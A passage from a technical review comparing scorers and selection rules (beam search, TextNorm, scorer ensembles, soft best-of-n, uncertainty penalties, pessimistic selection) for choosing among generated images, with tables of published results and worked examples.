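With 390 finished images per prompt, beam search guided by ImageReward reached an ImageReward score of 1.68, compared with 1.52 for independent selection. CLIPScore was also slightly higher with beam search (0.73 compared with 0.72), as was the aesthetic score (6.16 compared with 6.11). When the aesthetic predictor was used as the scorer instead, the aesthetic score was 7.75 with beam search and 7.19 with independent selection. ImageReward was again higher with beam search (0.95 compared with 0.87), and CLIPScore was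 0.67 with both methods. Beam search used about half as many network evaluations, because continuations of the same partial image share its earlier stages.

Both methods still lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67 when selecting for aesthetic score, so beam search did not avoid the scorer's bias. It raised the aesthetic score further for the same loss in CLIPScore. Riise and colleagues attribute beam search's success to the generator, which builds images from discrete units that are easy to reuse. Scoring only finished images probably also helped, because blurred previews could not distort the scores.

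## Which scorers and selection rules keep the gap small?

Pruning and tree search change which candidates the scorer evaluates, but they still rely on its scores. Two other approaches try to narrow the gap directly, either by improving the scorer or by keeping it and not always selecting the highest-scoring image. Most of the evidence from images is about improving the scorer, because the main studies of alternative selection rules used language models.

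### Comparing the prompt with contrasting prompts

Some images score highly for almost any prompt, for instance because they are attractive. Kim and colleagues correct for this with a method called TextNorm. It scores an image against the user's prompt and against several similar prompts with different meanings. For "a photo of two dogs", these could include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". The adjusted score is

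exp(r(x, c)/τ) / [exp(r(x, c)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(x, cⱼ)/τ)]

where x is the image, c the user's prompt, the cⱼ are the contrasting prompts and r is the ordinary score. A smaller τ gives differences between the scores more weight. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is high only if the image fits the user's prompt clearly better than the alternatives.

For example, these are ImageReward's scores for two images that Kim and colleagues published, where the user's prompt is "a deer and an orange":

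| Prompt | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange | 1.750 | 0.377 |
| a deer | −0.028 | 1.097 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.867 | −0.906 |
| a deer-like orange | 1.454 | 0.125 |
| an orange-like deer | 1.023 | 0.225 |

With τ = 1, the first image gets 5.75/16.17, or 0.36. The second gets 1.46/7.24, or 0.20, the same as if all five prompts had equal scores. The second image's highest score is for "a deer", so the orange is probably missing or hard to recognise.

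TextNorm removes any bias that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a scorer adds the same bonus to an attractive image for every prompt, the bonus multiplies the top and bottom of TextNorm's fraction equally and cancels out. The bonus cancels even when it correctly reflects how good the image looks, so that information is lost too.

Kim and colleagues tested a version that combines adjusted scores from ImageReward and PickScore. The table shows how often each scorer ranked a matching image above a mismatched one for the same prompt.

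| Correct rankings (%) | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 76.1 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| Counting prompts | 65.7 | 73.1 | 80.7 |
| Two-object prompts | 77.4 | 78.5 | 84.4 |

The improvement is largest for counting. On prompts for six of an object, ImageReward was right less than half the time for 12 kinds of object, and TextNorm for only one.

Much of the benefit seems to come from using two scorers. PickScore alone was right 76.4% of the time, averaged over all prompts. Contrasting prompts written by a language model raised this to 78.0%, and adding the second scorer raised it to 82.2%. Kim and colleagues do not report results for the two scorers combined without contrasting prompts. The choice of contrasting prompts also matters, since randomly chosen ones lowered PickScore's accuracy from 76.4% to 64.1%.

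The researchers also used TextNorm to select images from sets of 16, 64 and 256. People compared the four highest-scoring images from each method. Against ImageReward and PickScore, TextNorm won on prompt match two to three times as often as it lost, while its image quality was similar or slightly worse. This is direct human evidence on selected images, but the test somewhat favours TextNorm because the researchers had tuned its settings on the benchmark that supplied the prompts.

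The method has drawbacks even when the original score was right. With 20 contrasting prompts, each image needs 21 scores instead of one. Some contrasting prompts may also be true of a correct image. For example, an image of a deer and an orange does show "a deer", so a scorer that recognises this will lower the image's adjusted score.

### Combining several scorers

Averaging scores reduces error if the scorers make different mistakes. In the earlier normal model with s = 1, the best of 16 candidates has an expected quality of 1.25. Averaging two equally good scorers with unrelated errors raises this to 1.44, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 1.33. Adding a much weaker scorer can lower quality. If the second scorer orders random pairs correctly only 60% of the time and gets equal weight after rescaling, expected quality falls from 1.25 to 1.15.

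Ma and colleagues combined the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward into one scorer by averaging each image's ranks instead of its scores. This avoids comparing different scales and limits the effect of one scorer badly overrating an image. Suppose one scorer ranks an image first out of 64 and the other two rank it 40th. Its average rank is 27, so it loses to an image that all three rank 10th.

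On DrawBench's varied prompts, Gemini gave the images picked by the combined scorer the highest overall rating, as the previous section's table shows. The combined scorer also avoided the usual trade-off between how an image looks and how well it matches the prompt, raising the average aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.06 and CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.77. Gemini's rating is better evidence of improved images than these increases, because the aesthetic scorer and CLIPScore were both used to select the images.

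On T2I-CompBench, which measures only prompt match, the combined scorer did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories. Selecting from 64 images with ImageReward raised the shape score from 0.52 to 0.63, while the combined scorer raised it to 0.60. The score for number of objects rose from 0.62 to 0.68 with ImageReward and to 0.66 with the combined scorer. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the aesthetic predictor. When one scorer already fits the task well, adding others reduces the improvement.

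Bhatnagar found a larger loss when PickScore was added to the vision-language scorer InternVL3.5-8B. The share of prompts for which both automatic judges rated the image selected by best-of-16 correct fell from 58.8% to about 51%. Adding CLIPScore as well lowered the share slightly further. PickScore alone reached only 46.5%, so this looks like the case of a good scorer combined with a much weaker one.

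Another way to combine scorers is to penalise disagreement. Kim and colleagues did this for their general and counting prompts, using

average adjusted score − k · variance of the adjusted scores

If two scorers give an image 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. With k = 1, subtracting the variance lowers the image's score to 0.34, while an image that both scorers rate 0.5 keeps its 0.5. The penalty helps if the scorers disagree because one has overrated the image, but hurts if the image is correct and only one scorer rates it highly. The published results don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of averaging.

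### Larger models and other model families

Scorer size made little difference in Bhatnagar's tests, although a larger scorer may recognise more of what is in an image. Each scorer in the table answered one yes/no question about whether the image showed what the prompt described. The last column shows how often the scorer ranked a correct image above a wrong one, with correctness determined by the two automatic judges.

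| Scorer | Best-of-16 correct (%) | Correct rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion parameters | 58.8 | 81.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 61.8 | 82.8 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | 59.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 56.6 | 78 |
| Original VQAScore model | 54.1 | 74 |

The 38-billion-parameter scorer ranked images slightly better overall than the 14-billion one, but the images it selected were correct less often. This can happen because best-of-16 depends mostly on the few images with the highest scores.

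In the second human check, people judged 75.4% of the 38-billion-parameter scorer's selections correct, compared with 71.1% of the 8-billion-parameter scorer's. Scores from the automatic judges showed the same 4.3-point difference on those images, but the difference was only 0.8 points when Bhatnagar averaged over every possible set of 16. The images drawn for the human check therefore probably happened to favour the larger scorer.

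The larger scorers did better when the vision-language judge was used alone. On this measure, best-of-16 led the fine-tuned model by 2.0 points with the smallest scorer and by 4.9 points with the largest. Some of the increase may come from shared errors, since the InternVL scorers and this judge contain related language models. With the detector judge alone, as with both judges together, the 14-billion-parameter scorer ranked first and the other two differed little.

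At all three sizes, InternVL still agreed with the judges on only 66% to 69% of rankings for prompts that give several objects their own colours. This may be partly because the judges were much stricter than people on these prompts.

Replacing a good scorer with a larger version adds little to the total running time. The 38-billion-parameter model took 0.18 seconds per image and the 8-billion one 0.06 on the same machine. Generating the images takes most of the time, so Bhatnagar estimates that the larger scorer makes best-of-16 only about 8% slower. With a one-step generator, the percentage slowdown would be much larger.

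### Separate questions about each part of the prompt

A single yes/no question about the whole prompt doesn't show which part an image gets wrong. For "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", a vision-language model can instead answer five questions: Is there a laptop? Is it green? Is there a pizza? Is it pink? Is the laptop left of the pizza?

The way a scorer combines the answers can change which image is kept. Suppose the model gives one image a probability of 0.95 on four requirements and 0.20 on the fifth, which concerns layout, and gives another image 0.75 on all five. Their averages are 0.80 and 0.75, so the first image is kept even though its layout is probably wrong. The geometric mean, which Yin and colleagues used, gives 0.70 and 0.75, so the second image is kept.

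*Keystone*, by Fan, Cheng and colleagues, also bases its score on separate questions. The scorer's advantage in ranking previews, described earlier, doesn't show how often the delivered image is correct.

Bhatnagar used the vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a scorer and measured the delivered images with the detector judge alone, because it was the only judge that had taken no part in the selection. By the detector's verdicts, best-of-16 was correct for 60.8% of prompts when InternVL3.5-8B scored images with a single question, and for 64.0% when Qwen3-VL-8B scored them with separate questions. Adding the two models' standardised scores gave 64.7%.

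The combination therefore gained 3.9 points over the original scorer but only 0.7 over the question-by-question scorer alone. Most of the improvement came from including Qwen3-VL-8B rather than from averaging two model families. It is unclear how much of Qwen's advantage came from the separate questions, since the model changed too. Asking the same model both kinds of question would settle this.

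Separate questions take about 0.16 seconds per image in Bhatnagar's timings, compared with 0.04 for the single question. They also give the scorer more chances to reject a correct image. If each of five answers is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right for 86% of correct images. Questions about objects, colours and positions also don't measure how good the image looks.

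A scorer with explicit rules can do worse than a learned one. Bhatnagar also tried selecting with the GenEval reward on prompts with objects that GenEval's detector can recognise. Best-of-16 with this reward was correct for 43.2% of these prompts, compared with 46.0% with the single-question vision-language scorer.

### Reading text in the image

The gap should be smaller when the scorer can check the goal almost directly. Bhatnagar tested this on 200 prompts that ask for specific text of 3 to 53 characters. The scorer, PaddleOCR, reads the text in an image and compares it with the requested text. Without selection, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rendered the text correctly in 32.8% of images, and a version fine-tuned on this kind of reward did so in 57.5%.

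With PaddleOCR as the scorer, the original model needed about 5.6 candidates to match one image from the fine-tuned model. It would have needed 3.3 with a perfect scorer, and even 32 were not enough with the general vision-language scorer. On the main set of object prompts, the original model needed 7.5 candidates with a perfect scorer, and 32 were not enough with any of the practical scorers.

Errors by the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, weaken this evidence. It read the text in each image without being given the intended wording. On 60 hand-labelled images, about one in five of those it passed were wrong, and people did not check the final comparison. PaddleOCR also scores only the text, not whether the rest of the image matches the prompt or looks good, so selecting for text alone gives up any chance to improve those qualities.

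### Four selection rules on the same candidates

If a better scorer isn't available, the system can use the existing scores more cautiously. With rᵢ for the score of candidate i, three alternatives to best-of-n are:

**Soft best-of-n.** Khalaf and colleagues choose at random but favour high scores. Candidate i wins with probability

exp(λ · rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ · rⱼ)

At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

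**Uncertainty penalty.** Yu and colleagues, in the study of mathematics and reasoning answers described earlier, choose the candidate with the highest value of

rᵢ − k · αᵢ

where αᵢ estimates how unreliable the score is for that candidate, and k sets the size of the penalty.

**Pessimistic selection.** The rule that Huang and colleagues propose can be written for n candidates as a probability of

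max(0, rᵢ − c) / (n · β)

with the cutoff c set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Candidates that score below c have no chance of winning. A larger β spreads the choice over more candidates.

The table applies each rule to four candidates, with λ = 2, k = 1 and β = 0.4. The scores and uncertainties are made up.

| Candidate | Score | Uncertainty | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n | Uncertainty penalty | Pessimistic selection |
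|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 100% | 61.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| B | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.5% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Average quality if all scores are right | | | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.85 |
| Average quality if A's true quality is 0 | | | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

Pessimistic selection uses a cutoff of 1.0. A scores 1.0 above it and B scores 0.6 above it, and dividing these margins by 4 × 0.4 gives selection probabilities of 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B. The uncertainty penalty lowers A's score to 0.8 and B's to 1.4, so that rule selects B.

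All three rules do better than best-of-n if A is overrated and worse if the scores are right. When A is overrated, the uncertainty penalty does best because A's uncertainty is high. If that uncertainty were only 0.2, A would still rank first after the penalty.

### Soft best-of-n in practice

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, can choose λ for soft best-of-n. It starts from a set of outputs that have both a score and a trusted measure of quality, such as a rating from a scorer that takes more compute to run. It converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the λ at which stronger selection stops improving average quality. At that λ, percentile and quality have zero covariance among the outputs that soft best-of-n would deliver. If the covariance is positive, higher-scoring outputs are still better and λ should rise, whereas a negative covariance means λ is too high.

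HedgeTune can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n. If q(u) is the average quality at percentile u, the best n solves

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

This condition only finds a point where the curve is flat. As shown earlier, quality can have more than one turning point, so comparing quality along the whole curve is safer. The calibration data also need enough outputs near the top of the ranking, where a few badly overrated ones can determine the result.

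Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 language-model answers to a single prompt and built a scorer that ranked them correctly except at the top, where it reversed the order. When the reversal covered the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates. They also trained small scorers on preferences generated by a larger reward model. With these scorers, soft selection kept quality near its peak at large n, but if a scorer was wrong throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which is the same as not selecting.

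Reducing n can achieve nearly the same result as soft selection with less compute. If the rule uses percentiles instead of raw scores, soft selection with λ = 12 and many candidates delivers images at an average percentile of 0.917, the same as best-of-11. If the top 1% of images are badly overrated, soft selection delivers one of them about 11% of the time, and best-of-11 about 10%. Soft selection from 256 candidates would require generating about 23 times as many images as best-of-11. Khalaf and colleagues' own alternative, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of candidates and delivers the highest-scoring one. On the percentile scale, it comes very close to the reward-tilted distribution described in the previous section.

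Some evidence also comes from simulated robots. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed 75 short movements, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely. The soft selection column shows the result they highlight for each kind of error.

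| Simulator error | Highest score (%) | Soft selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5 | 45.8 |

The improvements are modest. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so chance could explain a difference of four points. Each row also uses a different strength of selection, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit. With an error-free simulator, always taking the highest score gave 49.8%, which is lower than soft selection scored with two of the faulty simulators. So either chance played a part or soft selection helped for reasons other than correcting the simulator's errors.

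Khattar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that discards every movement predicted to be unsafe and then chooses the remaining one with the most progress. With noisy positions, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. A filter can't remove errors that its scorer misses, so a system that first discards images with missing objects and then picks the most attractive one would have the same problem.

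Khalaf and colleagues did not test soft best-of-n on finished images. The closest image experiments are on FK-Steering, which uses the same exponential weights during denoising but still returns the highest-scoring finished image. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well soft best-of-n would select finished images.

### Penalising unusual candidates

An uncertainty penalty requires a way to tell when a score is unreliable. Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict the internal features that the scorer computes for an answer. They train it on ordinary answers from the generator, without quality labels. The network predicts the features well for answers like these and badly for unusual ones, so its squared prediction error serves as αᵢ.

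They trained this network only on school mathematics problems and tested it on a language model's answers to three sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | School maths, peak | School maths, 512 | Harder maths, peak | Harder maths, 512 | Reasoning, peak | Reasoning, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
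| Score with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on school mathematics. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the score worked better than using both, so adding the score made results worse at large n. In a separate test on school mathematics with 512 candidates, accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. At the 80% weight, accuracy was only 74.9% when the second network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the scorer's features.

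This result may not carry over to images. The best picture for an unusual prompt can itself be unusual, and the penalty would lower its score even if the scorer had rated it correctly. The risk is greatest on hard prompts. If a generator places the laptop on the wrong side of the pizza 98% of the time, a network trained on its output may treat that layout as normal and penalise the right one. Roy and colleagues found that scorers already tend to favour typical images, and this penalty could strengthen that bias.

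Kim and colleagues use a related penalty for disagreement between two scorers, which has been included in an image test. It doesn't directly punish unusual images, but it can't detect an error that both scorers make.

### Pessimistic selection and rare images

Huang and colleagues' rule limits how much more often any image is delivered, without estimating which scores are unreliable. For each image, take the ratio of how often the rule delivers it to how often the generator produces it. The rule maximises

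average score − (β/2) · average ratio among delivered images

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Using the ratio itself puts a much heavier penalty on making a rare image very common.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 11 when β = 0.1. An overrated kind of image that makes up 1% of the generator's output can therefore make up at most 11% of delivered images, however many candidates there are. In the earlier example, best-of-256 delivered such an image 92% of the time.

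The same limit applies to rare images whose high scores are correct. Suppose only 2% of images match the prompt, and a perfect scorer gives them 1 and all others 0. Best-of-96 returns a match about 86% of the time. With β = 0.1, pessimistic selection returns one only about 22% of the time, even with unlimited candidates. A smaller β would allow more matches, but it would also allow more overrated images.

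Huang and colleagues prove that their rule, unlike best-of-n, doesn't get worse as n grows if β is set suitably, but their experiments used language models. Yu and colleagues consider the rule too conservative in practice because it treats unusual outputs alike, whether or not the scorer is likely to have overrated them. For images, this caution would probably do the most harm on prompts that specify a position, where correct images are rare and selection can help most.
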